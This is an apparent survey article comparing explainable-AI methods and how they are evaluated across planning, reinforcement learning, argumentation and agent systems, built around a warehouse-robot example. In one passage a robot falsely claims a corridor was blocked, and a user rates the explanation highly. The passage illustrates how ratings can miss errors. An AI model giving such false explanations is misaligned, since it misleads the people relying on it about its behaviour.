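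At the 2024 Dagstuhl seminar, where researchers from several fields met to compare their terms, one group could not settle how to define "goal", according to the seminar report by Baier and colleagues. A user's goal, such as driving as fast as possible, can be part of a reward function, but some members thought of goals as symbolic descriptions of classes of states. For the warehouse robot, "be at the shelf" describes a class of states, and −1 per minute is a reward. A robot that takes 7 minutes when it could have taken 6 has achieved the goal of being at the shelf, but it has not maximised its reward.

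Papers use "counterfactual" for two different kinds of question. Bekkemoen (2023), in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, calls "why not?" questions contrastive, and uses "counterfactual" only for questions about what the agent would do in another situation or what would make it act differently. But *TREX* (2026) describes counterfactual methods as addressing why an agent chose one action over another, which Bekkemoen would call a contrastive question. This usage blurs Miller's distinction between a foil and a counterfactual.

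The meaning of "local" changes even more. *A Survey of Global Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, by Amitai and Amir, says that a local explanation concerns a decision in a specific state of the world, while a global one describes the agent's overall strategy. The planning method that Eifler and colleagues published in 2020 also has local and global explanations. As Saulières describes it, the local explanation responds to a question such as "why not use the short corridor?" by giving the drawbacks of using it. This counts as local because it answers only one question, but it applies to every plan that uses the corridor. The global explanation is a graph of all such dependencies.

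### Explicable, predictable, legible and transparent plans

Planning and robotics researchers have another set of words for behaviour that people can make sense of by watching it. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, reviewed this work and found that the words had "overlapping, and sometimes conflicting" meanings. They proposed the following definitions:

- An **explicable** plan is close to what the observer expects, given a goal she knows.
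- A **predictable** plan leaves her in little doubt about how the robot will finish, given a goal she knows.
- A **legible** plan leaves her in little doubt about which goal the robot is pursuing.
- A **transparent** plan is the same as a legible one, under a name that another group of researchers had chosen.

A small grid shows how one of these properties can hold without another. The robot moves one square at a time, never diagonally, and doesn't return to a square it has left. It can drive over the charging pad. The user knows the robot is going to the shelf and expects it to take a shortest route.

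| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | open | open | shelf |
| Second row | robot | open | charging pad |
| Third row | open | blocked | open |
| Bottom row | open | open | open |

The shelf is three moves away by any of three routes. The table compares two of them with a detour around the blocked square.

| Route | Moves | Shortest ways to finish after the first move | Explicable? | Predictable after one move? |
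|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up, right, right | 3 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Right, right, up | 3 | 2 | yes | no |
| Down and around the blocked square | 7 | 1 | no | yes |

The second route is explicable but not predictable, because after one move to the right the robot could still go up at once or carry on to the pad. The user would not have expected the detour, so it is not explicable, but it is predictable because once the robot has moved down, there is only one sensible way to continue. The same is true of the original warehouse trip, where the long corridor surprises her but she knows where it leads. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that a plan can be both predictable and inexplicable only once it is under way, because before the first move she would predict one of the routes she expects.

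Legibility matters when she doesn't know the goal. If the robot might be heading for the shelf or the charging pad, a first move to the right fits both. A first move up is not on the shortest route to the pad, so she can tell that the robot is going to the shelf.

Earlier researchers did not always distinguish these properties. Chakraborti and colleagues criticise a 2017 method that measured explicability by whether people could say which task each action belonged to. Someone may recognise what an action is for without having expected it. The warehouse user could label the trip through the long corridor "delivering the parcel" and still be surprised by it. The distinction between predictable and legible behaviour also matters in practice. Chakraborti and colleagues cite a 2015 study of people working with a robot, in which legible motion worked better for collaboration.

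### One observer with several hypotheses

The 2018 definition of explicability assumes that the observer knows the robot's goal, but the definition of legibility assumes that she does not. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) instead describes all three properties as effects on the beliefs of one observer. She has several hypotheses about the robot and updates their probabilities as she watches. One hypothesis is that the robot is doing something she doesn't know about, or has malfunctioned. This "unknown" hypothesis gives every possible behaviour the same small probability.

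The explicability of a plan is then proportional to the total probability of all the other hypotheses once she has seen it:

E(plan) ∝ Σ P(hypothesis | plan), summed over every hypothesis except "unknown".

Legibility is the total probability that an observer gives to hypotheses with the robot's true goal. Predictability is the probability that the observer gives to the ending the robot intends.

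Suppose the user is 95% sure of her main hypothesis, that the robot is heading for the shelf and prefers short routes, and gives the other 5% to "unknown". The six possible routes to the shelf on the grid are 3, 3, 3, 5, 7 and 9 moves long. If each extra move makes a route about 2.7 times less likely under her main hypothesis (a standard way to model imperfect planning), each three-move route has a probability of about 32% and the seven-move detour 0.6%. Under "unknown", each of the six routes has a probability of about 17%. Bayes' rule then gives her main hypothesis a probability of 97% after a three-move route. After the detour, the probability is only 40%, so she now thinks it more likely that something else is going on.

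This treatment also corrects a flaw in the older definition of legibility. If the observer considers only two goals, the robot can reveal its goal by taking an absurd route, as long as the route is even less sensible for the other goal. An observer who also considers the "unknown" hypothesis may conclude instead that the robot is broken, so in this account inexplicable plans are also illegible.

Sreedharan and colleagues tested this prediction with an office robot that might be fetching coffee or mail. Each participant saw part of one path and guessed the robot's goal. One path was roundabout and made it impossible for the robot to reach the mail, so by the older definition it should have clearly indicated coffee. But 27 of the 30 people who saw it answered that the goal was neither. When the path was direct, 28 of 31 correctly answered coffee.

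The difference is striking, but the researchers had encouraged doubt by mentioning that the robot might have other tasks and by adding a plant and a bin to the picture. No group saw the roundabout path without these additions, so the study doesn't show how people would react with less reason for doubt. In this experiment, the researchers also assumed that the path was inexplicable instead of asking participants to rate how surprising it was. The assumption is plausible, but it leaves half of the predicted link unmeasured.

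In a separate experiment that did measure surprise, 22 people rated nearly the same indirect route on two maps. They found it slightly more surprising on the map that offered more routes close to the expected one (8.2 out of 10, compared with 7.6). Sreedharan and colleagues had predicted this, because a robot that ignores many better routes is harder to understand than one that ignores few. The effect is small, and the experiment needs repeating because it had only 22 participants and a p-value of 0.04.

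### Rival classifications within reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning researchers don't agree on their own terms either. Many use two distinctions from work on classifiers. They separate local from global explanations, and intrinsic methods, which build a system that people can understand, from post hoc methods, which explain a system after training. Puiutta and Veith's *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which Bekkemoen believes was the field's first survey, used both distinctions, and *TREX* still describes them as commonly used. Other surveys have proposed different schemes. Milani and colleagues sort methods by the part of the agent they explain, Saulières by whether they explain a policy, a sequence or an action, and Qing and colleagues by whether they explain the agent's model, the reward, the state or the task.

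The table shows how four surveys classify two methods from earlier sections: reward decomposition, which splits action values by source of reward, and the car-driving programs that Verma and colleagues derived from a neural network.

| Survey | Reward decomposition | Program copied from a network |
|---|---|---|
| Puiutta and Veith | global, post hoc | global, intrinsic |
| Milani and colleagues | learning process and MDP | feature importance |
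| Bekkemoen | intrinsic: expected outcome | post hoc: copy of the agent |
| Saulières | single action: expected outcome | policy: readable substitute |

Puiutta and Veith call reward decomposition post hoc and the copied program intrinsic, while Bekkemoen does the opposite. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes reward decomposition as local and intrinsic, which contradicts Puiutta and Veith on both points.

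The critics seem to be right about reward decomposition. The method compares actions in one state, which makes it local by Puiutta and Veith's definition. The designer must divide the reward before training, so the method can't explain an agent that has already learned from a single combined reward. It doesn't quite fit their definition of "intrinsic" either, because the agent may still be an unreadable network. Bekkemoen addresses this by using three categories instead of two: agents that are readable in themselves, agents that designers modify before training to produce explanations, and agents explained after training. Reward decomposition belongs in the second. The distinction is useful to engineers, who need to know whether a method requires retraining.

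The copied program is harder to classify, because the label depends on how the program is used, not on how the method works. If the program controls the car, the explanation is intrinsic, because people can read the policy directly. If the network still controls the car and the program only helps people understand it, the explanation is post hoc.

Milani and colleagues group such programs with saliency maps because both can show which features matter for an action. Saulières acknowledges that a readable policy explains individual actions, but classifies it under explanations of a policy because the policy is its main product. Milani and colleagues call explanations of long-term behaviour "less-studied", whereas Saulières lists 88 works on readable policies alone in that category. Much of this difference comes from where each survey puts decision trees and programs.

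Surveys disagree even on what to call the subject. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* uses "interpretability" for a property of the system and "explainability" for something people do to it afterwards. Puiutta and Veith suggest using "interpretability" for both producing an explanation and presenting it in a way non-experts can understand. This disagreement causes little confusion because each survey defines its terms. The classifications cause more, since two surveys can adopt nearly the same definitions and still classify the same method differently.

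### Number of states and length of time

"Local" and "global" are also too coarse for behaviour that unfolds over time. Bekkemoen notes that copying a policy into a decision tree and summarising it with clips both produce global explanations. Only the tree, however, shows why the agent took a particular action. Bekkemoen also divides local explanations into those that refer only to the immediate situation and those that refer to later consequences.

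At the Dagstuhl seminar, the reinforcement learning group proposed two axes of locality, the number of states an explanation covers and the length of time it covers. An explanation can be local on one axis and not on the other. The axes overlap somewhat, because a longer period usually includes more states. They are easier to separate if the first axis counts the situations an explanation starts from, as in this table.

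| Field | Method | Starting situations | Time covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | saliency map | one | one moment |
| Reinforcement learning | reward decomposition | one | from the action to the end of the task |
| Multi-agent systems | reasons from a goal tree | one | from the action to the goal, without the steps between |
| Planning | comparison with a second plan | one | the whole plan |
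| Argumentation | dialogue that defends a plan | one | the whole plan |
| Reinforcement learning | a rule such as "I take the short corridor when my arm is folded" | many | one moment |
| Reinforcement learning | abstract policy graph | many | many steps |

Saliency maps and reward decomposition are both local in the usual sense, but only reward decomposition takes account of what happens later. Rules and policy graphs are both global, but a rule covers only one action at a time. Planning and argumentation seem more alike here than their different terms suggest, since both often explain a whole plan from a single starting point.

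The seminar's organisers complained that many methods explain either isolated actions or entire policies, and that summaries of policies are often too general to be useful. They did not count methods, so this is an expert judgement. The complaint applies better to reinforcement learning than to planning, where methods usually explain a plan, which already lies between an action and a policy. Saulières provides some supporting evidence. Only five of 31 works that explain an action by its expected outcomes present the outcome as a sequence. One of the five shows the best, worst and most likely sequences that could follow the action.

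Few of the methods described so far explain behaviour across a range of situations over a limited time. Suppose the warehouse manager asks what the robot does in the ten minutes after its battery runs low. A comparison of plans would cover one such occasion, and a rule would give only the robot's first action. A graph of the whole policy might contain the answer, but she would have to find the relevant part and follow it through several steps. She needs an explanation that covers every low-battery situation for ten minutes and leaves out the rest. The system that Boggess and colleagues built for teams of robots comes fairly close, because it can answer questions about a sequence of tasks.

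### Which differences are only verbal

Replacing a disputed word with its definition shows whether any disagreement is left. None is left between "transparent" and "legible" plans, because both reveal the goal. Most confusion over "model" also disappears when people say "task model" or "network". A practical difference remains, because a planner has a written task model to draw on and many learners don't.

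Other differences remain after this test. A planner seeking an explicable route through the grid could choose either three-move route in the table, but one seeking a predictable route would choose the one that starts by going up. One such counterexample shows that two definitions differ, but showing that they are equivalent requires a proof. Sreedharan and colleagues give one for explicability, showing that the Bayesian definition reduces to the older one if the observer has only one hypothesis besides "unknown" and expects the robot to plan optimally. The older definition is therefore a special case of the Bayesian one.

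Definitions can also differ in theory without making much difference to people. An experiment could test this for explicability, predictability and legibility by showing everyone the same set of plans and asking them to rate their surprise, predict the next move and guess the goal. If the plans ranked in almost the same order on all three measures, designers could safely treat the three as one property for that kind of task. If people were surprised by a plan but still predicted its ending correctly, as the grid suggests they would, designers would have to decide which property they wanted. In one experiment, Sreedharan and colleagues asked people how surprised they were and which goal they thought the robot had. The results can't settle the question, because each person saw only one path and didn't predict the next move, and the researchers used the answers about goals only to decide whose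 ratings to keep.

To compare the rival classifications, several researchers could independently sort the same methods using written definitions. They would probably agree about reward decomposition if "post hoc" were defined by whether the method works on an agent that is already trained. They might still disagree about a program copied from a network until they knew whether the program or the network was in control. That disagreement would be about what the explanation is for, so a better definition of "post hoc" wouldn't resolve it.

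## How each field judges whether an explanation works

Even with a shared vocabulary, the fields' results would be hard to compare, because each field has its own standard of success.

| Field | Usual standard | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | proof | the corrections make the plan optimal in the user's model, and no smaller set would |
| Argumentation | proof | the arguments defend the conclusion against every attack |
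| Reinforcement learning | match with the policy, or users' answers | a readable copy picks the same action as the network in most states |
| Multi-agent systems (BDI) | people's judgement | people rank one explanation above another |

Each field's criteria for judging explanations are habits rather than fixed rules. Baier and colleagues report that the Dagstuhl seminar had groups for planning and reinforcement learning but none for argumentation. The planning group wanted formal guarantees, such as soundness and bounds on quality, but it also listed understanding, trust and satisfaction. It suggested a "teach-back" test, in which users show that they understand a solution by explaining it to someone else. The reinforcement learning group listed faithfulness and robustness alongside users' performance and trust.

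In practice, evaluation is narrower than these lists suggest. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports that Milani and colleagues found user studies in only 16 of 74 papers (22%) on explainable reinforcement learning. Anjomshoae and colleagues found a higher share, 59%, for agents and robots that explain themselves.

### What each standard can miss

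Suppose the warehouse robot tells the user that the short corridor requires a folded arm. A planner can prove that this explanation is complete, because the long corridor is optimal in her corrected model. But the proof doesn't show that she will reach the same conclusion. If she doesn't work out that folding first would take 7 minutes in total, she will still think the robot should have folded its arm. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, in *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler*, use the term "inferential gap" for this difference between what the system and the user can work out.

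An explanation can also match the policy closely and still leave out what she needs to know. If the arm is unfolded at the start of 98 trips in 100, the rule "the robot always takes the long corridor" is right 98% of the time, but it doesn't mention the arm.

Now suppose the robot says that the short corridor was blocked when it was clear. She might give this explanation 5 out of 5 because it is brief and plausible. She would then wrongly expect the robot to use the short corridor on its next trip. The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* describes a driver who made a similar mistake with a self-driving car. The driver blamed a traffic cone for unexpected braking, but the car still stopped after the cone was removed.

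Ratings can reflect some errors in explanations. In *What Did My Car Say?* (2024), errors in a self-driving car's explanations lowered people's comfort, reliance, satisfaction and confidence in the car's driving. But a passenger can often check an explanation against the road, whereas the warehouse user may not be able to see the corridor.

### Naming an agent's goal

Towers and colleagues compared what people thought of explanations with what they learned from them. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman with different rewards, so that one tried to eat dots, one to eat energy pills and ghosts, one to survive, and one to lose a life as quickly as possible. They then showed 100 people a moment from the game with an explanation of one agent's behaviour, and asked which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Each person answered four questions for each of four explanation methods. Guessing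 would be right 25% of the time.

| What people saw | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of what the agent did in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence giving the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map for the next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

The two methods that show the future did best, but the reward forecast's lead came largely from one goal. Only the agent that tried to lose a life received negative rewards, so people could recognize it by the minus sign. With the forecast, they identified that goal 50.5% of the time but averaged only about 30% on the other three. The videos did better than guessing for all four goals, with accuracy ranging from 40.5% for eating dots to 69.3% for eating pills and ghosts. For the agent that tried to lose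 a life, their accuracy was about 45%, slightly below the reward forecast's.

With the saliency maps, people's most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that, for each goal, the network relied on different parts of the screen from those people considered important.

Self-rated understanding was a poor guide to accuracy. People felt they understood the next-action sentences almost as well as the videos, but they got far fewer answers right. They rated the reward forecast lowest, although it came second for accuracy. Confidence in individual answers was a useful guide to accuracy for the videos, where "very confident" answers were right 60% of the time and "unconfident" ones 31%. For the next-action sentences, "very confident" answers were right less often than "unconfident" ones, at 21% and 29%.

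The study used one game and members of the public recruited online, so it can't show how well the methods would work for developers, whose debugging work motivated the test. Some participants said the explanations or the task confused them, and the survey had no attention checks after the introduction. Asking about long-term goals favours methods that show the future. A saliency map explains the next action, so a test of next actions might have ranked the methods differently. Towers developed both of the methods that did best, which is another reason to repeat the comparison independently.

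### The case for measuring what people can do

Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that researchers should test whether an explanation helps people do something, because people can like an explanation that doesn't serve its purpose. Opinions may also depend on how a question is worded or on who answers it. The paper proposes five measures for explanations used in debugging.

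| Measure | A question about the warehouse robot | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Which corridor will it take? | may be easy to guess, and reveals little about long tasks |
| Goal | Is it trying to save time or battery? | requires several agents trained on different rewards |
| Subgoal | What is it trying to do in the next minute? | researchers have no agreed definition of a subgoal |
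| Counterfactual | What would have to change for it to take the short corridor? | the smallest change is expensive to compute |
| Time taken | How long does the user need to answer? | very noisy |

One suggestion for teams of people and agents is to measure their results, how long they take, and how often members get in each other's way.

These tests limit what an explanation may contain. If the question is which corridor the robot will take, the explanation can't include the answer. A counterfactual explanation is even harder to test, because "with a folded arm, I would have taken the short corridor" already answers the question of what the robot would have done with its arm folded.

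Gyevnar and Towers want to measure actionability, which they define as an explanation's ability to affect or change human behaviour. This standard is too weak by itself, because the false claim about a blocked corridor would also change what the user does. Most of their measures avoid this problem because they compare people's answers with what the agent actually does.

Gyevnar and Towers want to keep opinion measures, which can show whether people would choose to use an explanation. Comparing people's opinions with their test results also reveals overconfidence. Someone who is sure of a wrong answer may be worse off than someone who received no explanation, so Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a group that receives none.

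*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) combines both kinds of measure. Its 29 participants predicted an agent's next move without an explanation and then with one, and also marked statements they thought were false. The researchers could then compare the errors participants noticed with the actual errors. A weakness of the design is that participants may improve on the second attempt through practice alone.

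Opinions can also change as an explanation becomes familiar. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) reports that people who supervised a ship's collision-avoidance system liked explanations that compared its manoeuvre with alternatives, but warns that this may partly reflect an effect that usually fades.

### Notifications in a self-driving car

One of the largest studies of opinions comes from planning. At Dagstuhl, Claudia Goldman described a system that notifies passengers about what a self-driving car is doing. The notifications cover the car's next manoeuvre, a comparison with an alternative, or the value of the choice, and the system can show them on three schedules. She said the notifications can increase understanding and trust.

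*The value of real-time automated explanations in stochastic planning* (Goldman, Bustin et al., 2025) found mixed results when it tested explanatory notifications online with 800 people who experienced simulated drives. People who received the notifications reported significantly less misunderstanding than those who saw only an ordinary moving display. Understanding rose significantly among people who had used driver-assistance features before and among newcomers who didn't already distrust them. Trust rose in a smaller set of participants, including people over 60 who had used such features and didn't distrust them.

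The drop in reported misunderstanding is the strongest result because it isn't limited to a subgroup. The more subgroups researchers compare, the more likely one is to show an effect by chance, so the findings on trust need to be replicated. Trust ratings also don't measure whether passengers became better at telling when the car is about to make a mistake.

### A shared test suite and the danger of a scoreboard

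At Dagstuhl, the group on evaluation proposed an "xAI gym", a small software suite for testing explanation methods under the same conditions. A researcher would choose a task, an agent, a situation to explain, the purpose of the explanation and a way of judging it, then add the explanation method to be tested. The suite would come with a few options for each choice, and researchers could add more. It would report several scores for the method.

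The group worried that researchers would compete for high scores instead of trying to learn about their methods, as it said had happened elsewhere in AI. In the warehouse, for example, if the gym rewarded short explanations, the plan patch would get a perfect score because it is empty, but the user would learn nothing from it. A profile makes such tricks easier to spot than a single total would, but the group still thought the problem could be hard to avoid.

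Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, have designed a more specific test for reinforcement learning, called EvalXRL, but have no results yet. They plan to break an agent on purpose and give a language model an explanation method to help repair it. One fault makes an agent short-sighted by lowering its discount factor from 0.99 to 0.3. Another makes a temperature sensor read 5°C too high. The score is

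(P_repaired − P_broken) / (P_healthy − P_broken),

where P is the agent's performance, and the main score can't go below 0 or above 1. Suppose a healthy warehouse robot averages 6 minutes per trip, a broken one 10 and the repaired one 7. The score is (10 − 7) / (10 − 6) = 0.75. If the language model could get the average down to 8 minutes without an explanation, it would score 0.5 by itself, so the explanation method earns credit for only 0.25.

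This baseline matters because the language model can read the agent's code and might notice a discount factor of 0.3 without any explanation. Rachum and colleagues also include a run in which the model is told plainly what the fault is, to show how much of the difficulty comes from the repair itself. They predict that at least one method will make repairs worse for some fault, by drawing attention to a real symptom that isn't the cause.

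They also expect different methods to help with different faults. If they are right, ranking the methods by average score would hide the most useful result, which is how well each method helps with each fault.

### Language models in place of people

User studies are slow and expensive, so some researchers use language models as judges instead. *ORCAID* (2026), for example, has language models compare two readable copies of a policy and rate their explainability and trustworthiness from 1 to 5.

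*Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) tested how well language models' answers match people's by repeating an earlier human study with seven models as the participants. The study compared causal and counterfactual explanations of an app's decisions about either whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving or whether an unfamiliar chemical was safe. Participants rated how helpful the explanations were, predicted the app's decisions on new cases, and said how confident they were.

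The two best models reproduced six of the study's nine statistical results. All the models did best on the prediction task and worst on confidence. The smaller of two Llama models matched people better than the larger one, so size did not reliably predict how well a model agreed with people.

Matching six of nine results is weak support for replacing people with language models. If each result is treated only as significant or not, coin flips would match four or five of them, and these were the best two of seven models. The original study may also have been in the models' training data. The decisions were all single predictions, so the experiment doesn't show whether language models can stand in for people who have to follow a plan or a policy over time.

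Newer models are far more capable, but that could make them worse substitutes for human users. A strong model told that the short corridor requires a folded arm would immediately work out that folding first takes 7 minutes. The warehouse user might not, so researchers who tested the explanation on the model could wrongly conclude that it was sufficient.

Rachum and colleagues argue that a method which fails to help a language model is unlikely to help a person. This is doubtful for videos and heat maps, which people and language models may read very differently. They plan to compare the model's judgments with those of about 12 experienced programmers, and to use the benchmark only as a filter until then. Their better argument is that language models may take over more of the debugging from engineers. Where that happens, the models are the users, so the benchmark's value doesn't depend on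 their resembling people.

### An experiment that would compare the fields

Baier and colleagues argue that no existing explanation method is, in principle, confined to its own field, so researchers could test methods from all four on the same behaviour. They would need a task with a written task model that is also small enough for an agent to learn, such as a larger version of the warehouse. They would build a planner, a learned policy and a BDI agent that act identically on every trip shown to participants. Each participant would then see the same trips with one of six kinds of explanation:

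- none
- a plain list of the relevant facts
- the smallest correction to the user's beliefs
- a comparison of rewards by source
- the agent's beliefs, goals and preferences
- a dialogue in which the user can object

The list would contain everything the dialogue could reveal, so any advantage of the dialogue would have to come from its form.

Participants would predict what the robot does on new trips, say how confident they are, and rate the explanation. Some trips should include a fault, such as a sensor that wrongly reports an unfolded arm, to test whether people notice. Others should involve the arm that folds in 1 minute. The learned policy might not adapt to it, so these trips would show whether people had understood what kind of robot it was.

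The experiment would need about 170 people per group, or roughly 1,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 65% in correct answers if each person answered one question. The study of driving notifications was nearly as large, and asking each person several questions would reduce the number needed.

Before the experiment, the researchers would also record whether each explanation was provably complete and how closely it matched the robot's behaviour. They could then check whether either property predicts what people learn. If people given complete explanations did no better than people given incomplete ones, a proof of completeness would still help check the software, but planning researchers could not treat it as evidence that users understand.

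## Methods that have been carried from one field to another

An experiment like that would give each field its own agent to explain. It is a harder test to move a method to a kind of agent it was not designed for. Baier and colleagues based their claim, that no method is in principle confined to its own field, on methods from planning, reinforcement learning and robotics. They argue that each subfield picks its problems according to the information its systems have and what practitioners find pressing. (Argumentation has crossed over too, with its explanations of plans and MDPs.)

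The words "in principle" make the claim hard to refute, because almost any method will run on a new kind of agent if someone supplies what the agent lacks, such as a written task model. The transfers researchers have tried are more informative, because they show what had to be supplied and which guarantees no longer held.

### Finding preconditions by experiment

The warehouse user doesn't know that the short corridor requires a folded arm. This fact is written in a planner's task model but not in a learner's network. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to recover such facts from a simulator. The user supplies a list of concepts, such as "arm folded" or "battery full", and the system trains a classifier for each, using examples of states where the concept holds and where it doesn't. When the user proposes another plan, the system runs it in the simulator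 to see whether it fails or just costs more.

If an action in her plan fails, the system looks for the missing precondition:

1. List every concept that is absent from the state where the action failed.
2. Collect nearby states by taking random steps from states in the two plans.
3. Try the action in each. If it works in a state where a listed concept is absent, cross that concept off.
4. Report a concept that is still on the list.

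Suppose the user proposes that the robot drive straight down the short corridor while its arm is unfolded, its battery is half full and the lights are off. In the samples, the robot gets through once with a half-full battery and once in the dark, but never with an unfolded arm. The system therefore answers that the short corridor requires a folded arm. Saliency maps, reward decomposition and rules extracted from the policy all failed to give her this explanation. If the samples rule out every concept as a requirement, the system can infer that her vocabulary is missing a relevant one.

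When an alternative plan works but costs more, the system reports minimum costs for its actions, based on the lowest cost it recorded for each action when certain concepts held. In a modified version of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, a plan that avoids attacking a skull costs 20, and the system explains that attacking with the skull on the left costs at least 500. In the warehouse example, the system would answer that folding takes at least 3 minutes and the short corridor at least 4, for a total of at least 7 minutes, compared with 6 for the long corridor.

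Both kinds of answer rest on samples, so a coincidence can produce a wrong explanation. Suppose the short corridor worked in 20 samples and the arm was folded in all of them. If the arm is folded in half of all states, the chance of this being a coincidence is about one in a million, but if it is folded in 95% of states, the chance is 36%. The system therefore calculates a probability for each explanation. In tests on Montezuma's Revenge and two variants of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, it found the right fact every time, but its lowest probability was 0.51, in a case where the fact was very commonly true.

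Sreedharan and colleagues also tested their explanations with students. When 20 students compared an answer naming the missing precondition with one naming only the failed action and the state, 19 found the first more useful. For costs, 16 of 20 preferred the concept-based answer to a list of each step's cost. The alternatives were easy to beat because they gave no reason.

In the other test, 48 students played a version of Sokoban in which they had to turn on a switch before pushing the box. Whenever they broke this rule, they saw either the missing precondition or a saliency map, and had to start again. Those who saw the precondition finished in 44 seconds on average, compared with 134 seconds for those who saw the map. However, the precondition nearly gives away the solution, while the map only highlighted the area around the switch, which the students were told was where an AI agent would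 focus. A third group given only a hint to look at the switch would have shown how much the precondition itself contributed.

The method assumes that the agent's decisions are sound and explains them by the rules of the task, not by what happened inside the network. A planner uses those rules to choose its plan, so explaining the plan by the rules also explains how it was chosen. This may not hold for a learner, which might avoid the short corridor because of a few unlucky trips early in training. The user would still get the same answer about the folded arm. The method also covers only tasks where each action's result is certain, although Sreedharan and colleagues expect it to extend to tasks with uncertain results.

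### Reconciliation without a declared user's model

Model reconciliation has moved a shorter distance, from classical planning to MDPs, in *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues, 2019). The title is misleading for readers from reinforcement learning, where "model-free" usually describes a learner with no model of the task. Here the user's model is missing, and the robot still has a complete MDP.

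The fact that the short corridor requires a folded arm is one feature of the task model in classical planning, but in an MDP it is spread over the transition probabilities of many states. If the state includes the battery level as a whole percentage from 1 to 100, the fact becomes 100 separate entries, and a search for the fewest corrections would count it as 100 corrections. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore group entries into messages. For example, the message "the robot slips with probability 0.25 on grey cells" covers every grey cell and every action.

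They also had to separate explaining a policy from explaining behaviour, which classical planning had treated as one task. To explain a policy, the robot must correct the user's model until the whole policy is optimal in it, including in states she will never see. To explain behaviour, it only has to correct her model until what she saw is consistent with some policy that is optimal in that model. For example, if the robot didn't slip, it doesn't have to explain what it would have done after slipping.

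In one example, a warehouse robot sometimes breaks off a delivery to visit its docking station, which puzzles a new employee. Explaining that the station recharges the battery won't help if she thinks the battery is full. Instead, the system uses the learned predictor described earlier to estimate, from other people's answers, which steps will still look odd after a given set of messages.

This replaces a proof with a prediction. The predictor also evaluates each step separately and ignores the order of the messages. If the robot drove in a circle, each step might look reasonable on its own, and the predictor could fail to detect that the route as a whole was odd.

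A more basic obstacle is that learned policies are often not optimal. Suppose the robot has learned to take the long corridor even when its arm is folded, so the trip takes 6 minutes instead of 4. No true statement about the task would make this choice look optimal to the user, because it isn't. A planner with an optimal plan can always resort to listing every difference between the two models, but a flawed policy may have no complete explanation. Baier and colleagues still consider reconciliation relevant to reinforcement learning and report that very little work has applied it there. They don't mention this obstacle when they explain why subfields differ.

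*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms* (Finkelstein et al., 2022) works in the opposite direction. The user describes the behaviour she expected, and the system looks for a change to the task that would make the agent behave that way. The changes come from simplifications that planning researchers already used to speed up their searches, such as dropping a precondition. In the warehouse, dropping the folded-arm requirement would make the robot take the short corridor, so that requirement explains why the robot didn't take it. The learner doesn't need its own task model, but someone has to describe the environment in symbols, and checking a change may mean retraining the agent.

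### Summaries for planners

Fewer methods have moved from reinforcement learning to planning. Baier and colleagues observe that methods for communicating a whole solution are common in reinforcement learning but rare in planning, even though a plan can have thousands of steps and the policies that planners compute for MDPs can be at least as complex as learned ones.

One exception is *TLdR* (2020), by Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, which summarises policies for tasks with uncertain outcomes. It uses the planner's task model to work out landmarks, which are facts that must become true on the way to the goal, and the order in which they become true. If the long corridor were closed, the summary for the warehouse robot would be "fold the arm, then reach the shelf". A method such as HIGHLIGHTS instead picks moments from simulated runs using the agent's own action values.

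Such a summary has an advantage over clips because it doesn't depend on which runs someone simulated. It can still miss rare behaviour, though. For example, the robot's response to a pallet blocking its way is not a landmark, because most trips involve no pallet.

### Explaining a tree search

Monte Carlo tree search lies between automated planning and reinforcement learning. It plans by simulating possible futures from the current state, and most of its simulations follow the actions that have gone best so far. The resulting tree is often far too large to read. Game-playing programs for Go and chess combine this kind of search with values learned by a neural network.

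An, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic*, explain such a search to people who dispatch minibuses. Whenever a passenger requests a trip, the search recommends a vehicle. The dispatcher can ask whether the passenger will arrive on time, why the search did not choose another vehicle, or what would happen with that vehicle. The system translates the question into computation tree logic, a language that engineers use to verify software. A typical formula is

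AG (estimated pickup time ≤ requested time + allowed margin),

where A means "on every branch" and G means "at every point along it". The system checks the formula against the tree, and a template turns the result into text. In one example, the search has simulated about 150 futures. The passenger is late in about 10% of them, by 19 to 27 minutes, because the vehicle has around four other stops to make first.

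When a user asks about an option that the system has rarely simulated, the system searches that branch further before it answers. Suppose the warehouse robot simulates 100 trips, of which 97 take the long corridor and only 3 begin by folding the arm. Its estimate for folding then rests on three trips, and the user could fairly say that the robot barely tested her idea. An and colleagues compare this further search with the extra simulated runs that Boggess and colleagues use to explain learned policies for teams, so the two fields have arrived at similar techniques.

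The logic guarantees less here than it does in software verification, where "every branch" covers everything the program can do. In this setting it covers only the branches that the search has simulated, so a formula can hold throughout the tree and still fail in reality. Percentages are less misleading than a verdict of true or false, but they too depend on which futures the search explored.

In a survey, 82 people rated the text explanations, a map and a display of the search tree in five scenarios. In every scenario, the text explanations scored highest for understanding, satisfaction, completeness and help in judging reliability. This held whether or not people knew the algorithm. The survey did not test what participants had understood, and neither the map nor the tree included a written answer to the dispatcher's question.

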